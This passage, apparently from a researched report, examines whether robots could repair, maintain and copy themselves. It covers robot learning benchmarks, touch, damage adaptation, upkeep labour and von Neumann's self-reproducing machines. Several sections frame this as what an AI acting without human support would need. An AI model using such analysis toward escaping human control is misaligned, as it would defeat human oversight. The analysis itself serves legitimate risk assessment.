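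A year later, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, tested a newer model in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions each. They report that success rates often exceed 90% on tasks in the training data and are 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The robot could not do new jobs with several stages, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, from a single command, so a person had to talk it through each step. After the team trained the model on those spoken instructions, it did the jobs by itself about as well as it had with the coach. The robot still needs a teacher, but the teacher only has to know the job, not how to operate the robot.

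In their most interesting test, Ai and colleagues had their model fold shirts with a robot that had never folded laundry. All the folding data came from small, light arms, and the new arms were longer and much heavier. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also folded only with other robots, managed 80.6% when they controlled the new arms for the first time. In the small-arm recordings, operators usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model gripped it from straight above, which suited the larger arms better. This is a small example of a machine succeeding with a method that nobody had shown it for that task. Ai and colleagues caution that such behaviour may not be entirely new, because their data are so varied that they cannot be sure which tasks are truly unseen, and the model may be recombining skills it learned elsewhere.

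Three more papers, from other groups, report more mixed results on real robots. *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) compares its developers' model with π0.5 after training both on the same demonstrations. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents a model called VLAct. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) describes a cheap test bench that other laboratories can copy and reports results for several policies, including ACT, a smaller one that learns only from demonstrations.

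| Test on real robots | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report*: nine grasping tasks | 450 | 63% (π0.5: 47%) |
| *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report*: two long tasks | 100 | 45% (π0.5: 31%) |
| *Beyond Data Scaling*: VLAct, short tasks with one arm | 10 per task | 92.5% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling*: VLAct, tasks with two arms | 10 per task | 72% |
| *VLA-REPLICA*: ACT, familiar conditions | 50 | 18% |
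| *VLA-REPLICA*: ACT, changed conditions | 40 | 8% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but π0.5 did well in its makers' tests and failed in more than half of the grasping trials that a competitor ran. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Ten trials per task is also very few, since a policy with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in all ten about one time in nine.

Simulated tests can include many more trials, and they show the same weakness. *RoboDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs half the trials of some tasks with different backgrounds, clutter, objects and lighting. In *X2Real* (2026), all four policies got worse after changes of this kind, and the developers' own model fell from 53.9% to 34.3%. Robots therefore still perform much worse when conditions differ from those in training, even in tidy tabletop tasks.

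People still step in remotely at one company that packs orders with these models. In a statement on the Physical Intelligence website, that packing company praises a newer model partly because it causes "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

### Whether robots need touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks that most of this training leaves out the most important information, which is touch. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and needs about four times as long, even though she can still see and can still feel forces in her muscles and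 the rest of her hand.

A human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, which lets people tighten their grip before they drop it. Most robot hands have nothing similar, and most of the recordings that robots learn from contain no touch data. In 2025 the humanoid makers Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots on videos of people at work, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press.

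Brooks argues that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had first found good ways to represent the data. Speech recognition, for instance, builds on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so he thinks more data of the present kind will not help. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. They learn a policy, which maps what the robot senses to what it does next, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

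Benjie Holson estimates that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to about one to three centimetres. That is enough for folding towels, but much repair work needs greater precision. A bearing, for example, has to fit its seat to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

One reply is that other sensors can replace touch. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, had heard people compare robot hands to self-driving cars. Cameras cannot do everything eyes can, so many of these cars also use radar and laser scanners. A robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared. This is plausible, but the analogy does not show that it would work.

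*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) observes that software often makes up for poor hardware, and gives the example of Physical Intelligence's precise work with simple grippers. The espresso robot, for instance, had to lock a metal filter holder into a machine, which takes force and alignment, using three cameras and the positions of its own joints and grippers. Those positions may contain some information about force, because robot arms of this kind often have a controller that pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. If the controller acts like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and the hand stops four millimetres short of its target, something is pushing back with two newtons, about the weight of an apple, though friction in the gears would hide lighter touches.

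Physical Intelligence also tested its model in December 2025 on a list of household tasks that Holson called a humanoid Olympics, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. Brooks cites the list as evidence of how far robots have to go. The company says on its website that it solved a series of these tasks after extra training on them. Ai and colleagues later reported that their general model could make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out about as well as models with extra training for each task.

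These results show that Brooks overstated the need for touch in some cases, but his argument still applies to much of repair. A mechanic starting a screw feels whether the threads have caught, and a plug deep inside a casing may click into place where no camera can see it. The match test supports both sides, because the woman was slow without feeling in her fingertips but did light the match. A slow robot might be good enough for an AI that has no customers to keep, unless the work has to be finished before something cools, leaks or sets.

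### Bodies or brains

The argument over touch is part of a wider one about what limits robots most. Cotra leans towards thinking it is the "brain", as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, the thousands of humanoids that companies already make could become useful after a software update. Lee thinks current bodies also fall short in their hands, balance, battery life, reliability and repair costs. If so, robots would need better hardware before they could benefit fully from better software.

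Remote control can help show whether a robot's body or its brain limits it more. If an expert can do a task by operating the robot remotely, the body is good enough for that task. If a policy does worse than the expert, the brain is the tighter limit. If the expert also does much worse than a person with bare hands, the body or the remote controls cause that gap.

In the shirt-folding test, the policy almost matched the experts, and both failed about one time in five. Nearly anyone can fold a shirt by hand, so most of those failures came from the robot's body, the controls and the experts' lack of practice with those arms. The espresso and laundry results suggest that training was the tighter limit on those tasks, because it halved the failures with the same arms. Cotra's view fits the evidence better for work that an expert can already do through a robot, but Lee and Brooks may well be right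 about tasks that depend on fine touch. If an expert cannot start a small screw through a robot's gripper, even a perfect policy might not manage it.

### Long chains of steps

A repair consists of many steps, and a single bad one can ruin it. Suppose a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that it completes 200 steps without an error is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If it detects and corrects 95% of its errors, only one step in 2,000 is left with an error, and the chance of success rises to 0.9995^200, or about 90%. In general, if each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability *p* and the robot corrects a share *c* of its errors, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*. Correcting 95% of errors therefore improves the chance of success as much as making one-twentieth as many errors.

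A 90% chance of success may still be too low. At the same rates, a job with 2,000 steps would succeed only 37% of the time. The tests of new tasks also don't justify assuming 99% success per step. If a repair consisted of ten jobs, and each succeeded 80% of the time, as in the model's better results on unfamiliar tasks, the whole repair would succeed about 11% of the time.

*WorldLeague* (2026) provides some evidence on recovery. In this benchmark, general-purpose AI models direct robots with commands such as "grasp". When a command stopped before completion, the models completed the next one 57.75% of the time and at least one of the next three 88.75% of the time. If 88.75% were the share of errors corrected, the 200-step job would succeed about 80% of the time. That estimate is probably too high, because completing another command does not necessarily undo the damage, and the original problem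 recurred in more than half the cases.

Real errors are also correlated. If a robot fails because it has never encountered a certain type of clip, it will probably fail on every clip of that type, and trying again will not help. It may still do every job that doesn't involve those clips perfectly. An average success rate of 99% per step could describe robots that all make occasional errors, or a hundred robots of which one always fails and the rest never do. In the second case, 99% of the 200-step jobs would succeed.

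Factories limit the effect of errors by inspecting work in stages. Suppose a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and builds a product in ten stages of 20 steps. It completes each stage without an error 82% of the time. When inspection finds a bad part, the robot throws it away and repeats that stage, so on average it does each stage about 1.2 times. If it could inspect only the finished product, it would have to build about seven and a half products for every good one. Error-prone robots can therefore do assembly, provided that inspection is reliable and there are enough spare parts. Errors matter more in repair, because the robot usually has only one broken machine to work on. If it strips the thread in a pump's casing, it can't start again unless a person or another machine can make a new casing.

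## How robots detect, work around and repair damage

When a robot breaks, a person or machine has to detect the fault, locate it, keep the robot useful until it is repaired, replace the part, recalibrate the robot and test it. Robots have become good at working despite damage, and some can change their own batteries, but technicians still do most of the rest.

### Noticing and locating a fault

A robot can detect many faults by comparing its sensor readings with the expected values. For example, lifting an empty arm might draw three amps of motor current instead of the usual two. Software can raise an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. A limit that is too low makes the robot stop needlessly, while one that is too high lets a worn part run until it breaks. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reported that most makers of industrial arms were already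 introducing software that warns of failures in advance.

An alarm does not identify the broken part. A current reading one amp too high could come from a dry bearing, a dragging brake or a faulty sensor. A technician would choose a test whose result depends on the cause, such as releasing the brake and lifting the arm again.

*Resilient Machines* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that chose such tests itself. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and at first it had no information about how its parts were connected. It made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then built 15 models of the body that might explain the tilt, and searched for a movement on which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, the program revised the models, and the cycle began again. After 16 movements, the program used the most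 accurate model to work out a way of walking.

When the lower part of one leg came off, the robot went through the same cycle, starting from its best model. It inferred that the leg had become shorter and devised a new gait. This took about 250,000 simulations but only 16 physical movements, whereas earlier methods that relied on physical trial and error needed hundreds or thousands of movements. After the damage, the program kept the known arrangement of limbs fixed and adjusted only their sizes. This made the task easier, but it meant the program could find a shortened leg but not, for example, a seized joint.

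### Working around the damage

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, had a damaged six-legged robot find a new way to walk without first diagnosing the fault. They argue that diagnosis requires expensive sensors and that engineers cannot foresee every fault. An injured dog can try different ways of limping until one hurts less, without knowing which ligament it has torn. The robot also learns by trial and error, but it starts with a large stock of gaits prepared in advance.

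To prepare a six-legged robot for damage, a computer simulates millions of gaits and describes each by six numbers, one for the share of time each foot spends on the ground. With five possible values for each foot, there are 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. The computer keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination, and the resulting map holds about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it tries a promising gait from the map. If the map predicts 0.30 metres per second and the robot reaches only 0.05, the program lowers its prediction for that gait and, by smaller amounts, for similar ones. One failed trial can therefore rule out many similar gaits. The search stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the best speed the map still predicts for any gait.

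Cully and colleagues ran 40 trials of this procedure in each of six conditions and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
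| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With damaged or missing legs, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and eight attempts to find a new gait. In another test, an arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin. With each of 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, it found a way to do this in less than two minutes, usually in less than 30 seconds.

Newer robots can adapt in seconds because they no longer need a separate search. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated simulated robots, with legs or wheels and very different proportions. The policy can use up to about 18 seconds of its recent experience, while most walking policies use a few tenths of a second. Its weights stay frozen, and it adapts based on the effects of its latest commands.

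In one demonstration, Liu and colleagues locked a knee of a real four-legged robot while it was walking. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two to three seconds, although its training had included no three-legged robots. In another, they cut off the robot's lower legs. It stepped in place at first, then began to walk by swinging its thighs much further. This took seven to eight seconds according to the paper's text, but "tens of seconds" according to a caption. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations, so it is hard to tell how reliable the recoveries are.

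Other recent work follows Cully and colleagues more closely. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that finds new gaits for a six-legged robot with whole legs missing. The tests included a real robot, but the paper leaves partly damaged legs to future work. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated 108 cases in which each attempt began wherever the last one had left the robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches an intact robot, the new method's final gaits scored 0.106 higher on average than those of a method modelled on Cully's, and very poor results were 27.8 percentage points less common. Scores were still low after a leg broke or came off, and Kim did not simulate the detection of damage.

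Working around a fault is therefore the step that machines do best alone, but the fastest methods help little with the next step, repair. LocoFormer can walk with a locked knee without reporting which knee is locked, and a repairer would need to know that to replace the part. Cully's map does give a clue, because after the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits that still worked were those that used that leg least. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) presents a program that uses a written description of the damage to predict how the robot will move, but a person or another program has to write that description. The slower approach of Bongard and colleagues is more useful for repair because it produces a model of what is wrong.

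### Replacing batteries and limbs

The battery is the easiest part for a humanoid robot to replace on itself, because the robot's maker can choose where it sits and how it connects. In July 2025, the Chinese company UBTECH announced the Walker S2, a humanoid that swaps its own batteries (Lin, 2025, *Meet Walker S2*). According to UBTECH's *New Generation of Industrial Humanoid Robot*, a swap takes three minutes. The robot carries two batteries, so it can run on one while it changes the other.

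Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) also lists a three-minute battery swap for its humanoid, Atlas, whose battery lasts four hours and takes an hour and a half to charge. Atlas could work about 73% of the time if it had to wait for its battery to charge, and almost 99% with swaps. The battery figures come from the makers themselves. MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies as pilots and concept tests so far. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, keeps an hour of battery life in reserve because a robot that ran out mid-task would need someone to recharge it by hand.

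The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that all of Atlas's limbs can be replaced in under five minutes. Boston Dynamics lists a "customer self-repair certification" among the robot's features, so it presumably expects trained people to do the work. A robot with one good arm would struggle to replace the other, but a second robot might be able to do it. The company also says that a skill learned by one Atlas can easily be deployed across a fleet, so only one robot might need to learn to change limbs.

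Modular limbs make repair on the spot easier because the robot only has to undo a few connectors, which is closer to changing a battery than to pressing a new bearing into an elbow. Someone still has to mend the old arm or make a new one, which requires fine fits that robots trained on demonstrations find difficult. But a workshop has fixtures to hold the arm, specialised machines and the means to inspect each stage, none of which is available to a robot lying on the floor of a mine. Some experimental robots can take modules from other robots, though this matters more for reproduction than for repair.

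### Materials that mend themselves

A cut finger heals without a spare part. In his debate with Cotra, Lee said he did not think anyone knew how to make something similar by traditional manufacturing, and that the human hand might therefore always have an advantage. Some plastics can heal in a limited way. One kind contains tiny capsules of liquid that burst when a crack reaches them, and the liquid hardens in the gap. This can close a crack in a casing but cannot rewind a burnt-out motor, and each capsule works only once.

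In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) counts self-healing materials and small repair robots as two ways for an AI to maintain its hardware. He concludes that full independence could take more than a century, but he got his difficulty ratings by asking chatbots, so the estimate deserves little weight.

Soft robots can instead use materials that fail gradually and are simple to patch. They need such materials because their actuators often last only hours or even minutes of continuous use. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, built a soft wrist from plastic lattices that can lose several struts and still work. People cut the struts with scissors, melted them together and glued them back. The wrist estimates forces from how its lattices bend, so each of these changes made its estimates wrong.

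To correct errors in the wrist's force predictions, the team had trained a neural network on about six hours of recordings from intact and damaged lattices. The network makes a set of force predictions, each suited to a different kind of damage, and the program finds the weighted mixture that best matches a few seconds of new measurements. Adaptation took less than a minute and reduced the prediction error by 90%. The wrist needs a known weight or a force sensor for comparison, and a person still has to apply the glue.

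### Recalibrating and testing

Even a good repair changes a robot. In experiments by Cully and colleagues, a robot with a makeshift repair to the tip of one leg walked at half its normal speed using its standard gait, and it had to adapt before it could walk properly again. A new arm causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because its joints will not sit at exactly the angles the software expects. For decades, technicians have followed set calibration procedures after changing a motor or sensor.

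Robots can do part of this by learning a new model of themselves. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) describes a method that locates an arm's joints from camera images, joint readings and a few measured positions of its tip, without design drawings. On a real arm with six joints, the learned model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the calibrated standard model. An error of 6.4 mm is still hundreds of times too large for fitting a bearing, so the robot would need feedback from its sensors for the last few millimetres. Learning from images also requires good ones. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) reports that an earlier method relied on clean pictures of the robot against a white background, and describes software added to cope with clutter and noise.

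A final test has to last long enough to expose a bad repair. Kim found that a gait could look good in a trial of less than a second and then deteriorate, so he scored each final gait over a separate three-second run. A repaired gearbox might need a week under load. A robot can run such a test by itself, but people usually decide how long it lasts and what counts as passing.

### How long robots run between failures

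Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* provides some of the few published field data on humanoid robots. The company's Figure 02 robots worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant, loading parts for welding. BMW Group says the deployment lasted ten months. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures". The forearm failed most often because it packs three joints and their electronics into a small, hot space. Figure's engineers used what they learned to design the next model.

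heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* reports that one goal was to have no human interventions, but Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met their goals. If "minimal" meant three failures in 1,250 hours, the robots averaged about 417 hours between failures, and if it meant ten, they averaged 125. The 1,250 hours amount to only seven and a half weeks of continuous work, which is too short to show how long a humanoid lasts before it wears out.

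Makers of industrial arms claim averages of 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. An average of 100,000 hours means that a thousand arms running for 100 hours each would have about one failure among them. If the arms are new, that average is little help in predicting when their gears will wear out. Sickler, a vendor in the industry, mocks the conclusion that a new robot "will run up to 43 years before it fails". Bolted-down arms also never fall over, so even accurate figures for them would overstate a humanoid's reliability.

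### The labour needed for upkeep

A population of robots can maintain itself only if its members provide at least as much labour as their upkeep requires. Let R be the hours of labour needed to repair a failure, M the hours a robot works between failures, B all the hours of labour needed to build a replacement, and L the hours a robot works before it is beyond repair. Each hour of work then causes, on average, R/M hours of repair and B/L hours of building. The robots can keep themselves going on their own labour if

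R/M + B/L ≤ 1.

The inputs here are assumptions, because there are no published figures for the hours of repair and building. If a robot needs R = 10 hours of repair for every M = 100 hours it works, repairs take 10/100 = 10% of the robots' labour. If it takes B = 2,000 hours to build and works for L = 10,000 hours, replacements take another 2,000/10,000 = 20%. That would leave 70% for everything else, including the power stations and data centres that an AI would need.

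Suppose Lee's robot, whose elbow motor wears out after a week, works all 168 hours and is then scrapped because nobody can repair it. B/L is then 2,000/168, or about 12. Replacing each robot would take the labour of about twelve others, so the population would die out. If instead another robot could fit a new motor in ten hours, and making the motor took another 50, R/M would be 60/168, or about 36%. With the same 20% for replacements, the population would easily pass the test.

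Whether robots meet the condition also depends heavily on skills they are still learning. If every job took them three times as long as assumed, upkeep would take up 90% of their labour. If each attempt at a ten-job repair took ten hours and each job succeeded 80% of the time, the average repair would take 93 hours, and upkeep would need 113% of the robots' labour, even if failed attempts did no further damage. If each job succeeded 90% of the time, upkeep would need 49% of their labour. Better hands or software could therefore allow robots to sustain themselves when they would otherwise die out.

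B is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate because it includes the labour needed to make the motors, chips and steel, and to maintain the machines that make them. The condition also covers only labour, so a population that met it could still stop because it lacked a spare part.

### Lee's argument from repair costs

Lee thinks people tend to underestimate how hard it is to turn a working prototype into a durable product. He imagines a humanoid that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body, given food and care, can work for decades.

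Lee's main example is a much simpler machine, the delivery robot made by a company called Starship. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see these robots, which were boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that they needed human labour to maintain, and that the margins were thin.

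This is good evidence about how quickly companies adopt robots, but weaker evidence about whether robots could maintain themselves. Suppose each hour of delivery requires six minutes of repair by a technician paid $40 an hour. That adds $4 to the cost of every hour, which could ruin a business that sells cheap deliveries. For robots that repaired each other, the same six minutes would be a tenth of their labour. Factories need even higher reliability. IEEE Spectrum points out that 99% reliability means about five hours of downtime a month, and a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. An AI without customers could tolerate much more downtime. Lee could fairly answer that such an AI would first have to get its robots from companies that have customers.

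The upkeep condition does not depend on the number of robots. One reply to Lee is that enough cheap robots could constantly mend or replace one another. He concedes this for a thousand robots but thinks running a modern society takes tens of millions. Both the reply and the concession seem to put too much weight on numbers. A thousand robots that each need twelve hours of labour for every hour they work will fail just as ten million would, unless someone else makes the replacements. Low prices don't guarantee success either, because a robot that takes half as much labour to build but lasts a quarter as long needs twice as much labour for replacements.

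The number of robots does matter indirectly. A large population can specialise, which should reduce the hours per repair, but it is also spread out, which adds travel time. Lee mentions mines in Chile, telephone poles and crawl spaces, where somebody has to be on site for the 1% of a job that a machine cannot do. If a repair robot had to travel 40 hours to reach a ten-hour job, R would rise from 10 to 50, and upkeep in the example above would take 70% of all labour instead of 30%.

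Lee also says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most work if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Larger screws and limbs that unlatch would likewise make the robots themselves faster to repair, even if the robots doing the repairs had no better hands.

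## How a machine can copy itself

Repair only delays a robot's final failure, so a population of robots also needs replacements. To make these themselves, robots would have to build machines as complex as they are. An old objection holds that this is impossible, because a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product plus rules for doing the work, and so must be the more complex of the two. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the screws it cuts. If the objection is right, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, until the line died out.

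In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), John von Neumann discussed the objection that a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. He noted that the opposite seems just as obvious to people who think about living things, because organisms produce organisms like themselves and, through evolution, more complex ones. Biologists did not yet understand organisms well enough to settle the matter, so von Neumann designed a machine on paper, where he could specify exactly what every part did.

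### A constructor, a copier and a controller

Von Neumann had outlined the design a year earlier in a talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The design combines three machines with a description.

The constructor, A, can build any machine X from a stock of parts if it receives a description of X, written D(X). The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off. The description is a physical object, a long chain of rigid pieces in which a side piece stands for 1 and a missing side piece for 0.

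A chain is much easier to copy than a machine. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so a copier would struggle to keep track of which parts it had already listed. A chain has a beginning and an end, so the copier can work along it piece by piece.

Suppose that C starts with one copy of D(X). It then runs through four steps.

1. B turns the single copy of D(X) into three.
2. A reads one of them as instructions and builds X, using up that copy.
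3. C attaches the second copy to X and releases the pair.
4. The third copy stays with the parent for the next round.

In the lecture, B makes only two copies, which leaves the parent without a description. Arthur Burks, who edited the book, added that a third copy solves this.

So far X could be any machine, such as a lathe. Von Neumann's trick was to let X be A + B + C. The process then starts with

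(A + B + C) + D(A + B + C)

and ends with two of the same. None of the three machines can reproduce by itself, since A only builds, B only copies chains and C only operates switches. Nor is the argument circular, as von Neumann pointed out, because A, B and C work for any X and he had defined them completely before he chose this one.

The offspring needs a description too, but a description that lists every symbol separately cannot include a description of itself. Suppose that describing the three machines takes a million symbols and that each symbol of the description needs at least one more to describe it. The description's length *n* would have to be at least 1,000,000 + *n*, which is impossible. Adding a second description to cover the first would not help, because the second would also have to be described.

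Von Neumann's design avoids this infinite regress by using the description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. A workshop that has drawings and a photocopier can do the same. The drawings have to show how to build every machine in the shop, including the photocopier, but they don't have to show the drawings themselves, because the photocopier duplicates them. Freitas and Merkle note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that biologists later found the same double use in DNA, which cells both translate and copy.

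A machine can copy its description either before or after building from it, as long as a complete description survives. In his lectures, von Neumann had the description copied before the constructor read it, while in the version for his later grid model, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, the parent builds first and copies the description afterwards.

A machine needs a description of its product and rules for building it. It can give the product the same rules and a copy of the same description, so the product doesn't have to be simpler than its parent, contrary to the old objection.

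### What the offspring inherit

A machine that made only copies of itself would be of little use. Von Neumann therefore considered a description that also covers another machine, P, which might wind motors or make solar panels. The offspring then consists of A + B + C + P and a description of all four, as does every later generation.

In this design, offspring inherit only changes to the machine's description, as Rocha (2025) explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes. A robot with a bent arm will build offspring with straight arms, provided that the bend doesn't spoil its work, because it builds from the description and not from its own body. If the description changes to specify a bent arm, all later generations will have one.

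Most random changes would be harmful. A change to the description of A, B or C would usually leave the next generation unable to reproduce. A change to the description of P would give the offspring a different P, which they would pass on. Von Neumann wanted machines to be able to inherit changes because he hoped they could evolve to solve harder problems than their designers could. He also used this ability to distinguish real self-reproduction from the growth of a crystal, which repeats its pattern but has no description to vary.

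Robots that copy themselves do not pass wear on to the next generation, which is an advantage for a robot industry, but they do pass on copying errors. Suppose a description has a million symbols and the copier gets one symbol in a million wrong. Only about 37% of copies will then be perfect, and after ten generations only about one line of descent in 22,000 will still have the original text. Checking each copy against the original almost removes the problem. If the check misses one error in a million, only about one copy in a million will contain a mistake.

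Owners might prefer such checks to letting their machines evolve. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proposed machines that would reproduce on seashores so that people could harvest them. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he advised against letting such a machine evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

### The complexity threshold

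Von Neumann concluded that the old objection, that machines can make only things simpler than themselves, is true of simple machines but stops being true above some minimum number of parts. Above that number, a machine can build others as complex as itself, or more so. He thought the number was probably "in the millions" if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds, but he admitted that he had no good estimate.

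The number of parts needed depends on what counts as a part. *From Idea to Reality* gives about 200,000 cells for von Neumann's later grid-based design, including its description. A cell is not the same as a floating part, so this figure doesn't refute his guess, but it shows how rough his guess was. Rocha stresses that the threshold applies to machines that can pass on changes and grow more complex; a machine that only copies itself can be much simpler.

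*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the idea more exact. It assigns each system a "generation rank" and proves that, in most cases, the offspring's rank is lower than the parent's. A system can avoid this decline if and only if its rank reaches a threshold. From this the paper derives the minimum information needed to specify such a system.

A humanoid robot with a modern processor has far more parts than the threshold von Neumann thought necessary for reproduction. Some of his parts were switches, and a modern processor contains billions of transistors, each of which works as a switch. But the parts also have to be organised into something that can construct, copy and control. A warehouse full of televisions has more than enough parts, but it can't build a television because its parts aren't organised in this way.

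### Floating parts and a grid of cells

Von Neumann described two main versions of his machine. Burks called the earlier one the kinematic model, because it deals with movement and position but not with force or energy. The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of parts, catches the ones it needs, and joins them together.

Von Neumann looked for parts that were neither too capable nor too simple. He warned that if each part could already do what a whole organism does, "you obviously have killed the problem". If the parts were atoms, the designer would get lost in physics and chemistry before reaching the question of how to organise them.

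Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who had heard von Neumann speak in June 1948. Four of them handle signals, including one that sends a signal only if it receives two at once. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when it gets a signal, a tool that welds parts together and a tool that cuts them apart. To fasten two girders, the machine uses muscles to pull their ends and the welding tool together, sends a signal to the tool, and lets the muscles relax. It identifies a loose part by touching it with two signalling elements and checking how the part responds to a signal. A girder does not carry the signal, and a muscle contracts.

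This was easy to picture but hard to treat mathematically. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the floating parts with a cellular automaton, a grid of square cells that all follow the same rule. In von Neumann's version, each cell is in one of 29 states. At each time step, its new state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours.

One of the 29 states is blank. Eight carry ordinary signals, which transmit information, and eight carry special signals, which can turn blank cells into working ones or working cells blank. Four states combine, branch and delay signals. The other eight occur only briefly, while a blank cell is changing into another type. The machine builds by extending an arm of signal-carrying cells into a blank area and sending pulses down it, which change the cell at the tip into the required type. It builds its offspring switched off, gives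 it a copy of the description, starts it with a pulse and withdraws the arm.

The grid allowed von Neumann to specify every step exactly, though he never finished the design and Burks showed how to complete it. But the grid also made construction much easier than it is in the physical world. Nothing has to move, and the material never runs out because any blank cell can become any part, whereas a floating-parts machine has to find a part such as a muscle before it can install it.

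### Computer versions and simpler copiers

No 1950s computer could have run von Neumann's grid machine. Umberto Pesavento and R. Nobili produced the first working version in 1994, which Pesavento describes in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*. They added three states to the original 29 so that signals could cross without interfering, which made the machine much smaller.

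In their program, the same symbols serve as both instructions and data. The description is a row of cells that stand for ones and zeros. To copy it, the machine marks a new cell for each 1 and leaves one blank for each 0. To build, the machine reads the same row in groups of five. The group 11001 moves the building arm one cell to the right, 10101 moves it up, and 11101 sends the pulse that starts the offspring. A counter inside the machine tracks the current stage and opens or closes gates to send the symbols to the right place.

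Von Neumann's machine can build anything that its description language can express, which makes it a universal constructor. Pesavento notes that Christopher Langton showed a machine can reproduce itself without this ability. Langton's example, from the 1980s, is a small loop of cells that can make other loops but not much else. The instructions for making another loop circulate around it.

Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, calls universality "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself. He also points out that a constructor that can build a very wide range of things may still be unable to build itself. Von Neumann avoided this problem by considering only machines that start switched off, which included his constructor. In the physical world, a 3D printer can make an endless variety of plastic shapes but not its own motor.

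To do without human factories, robots therefore need to be able to build every part of themselves and of their own factories, but they don't need to be able to build anything else.

### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann acknowledged that by taking the parts as given, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. His design shows that it is logically possible for a machine to copy itself, but not that any particular machine could do so with real materials.

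The floating parts arrive finished, so somebody or something has to mine the ore, refine it and make the girders and muscles before construction begins. Von Neumann also left energy out of his first design. He thought of adding a battery later as another kind of part, but somebody or something would still have to make and charge the batteries.

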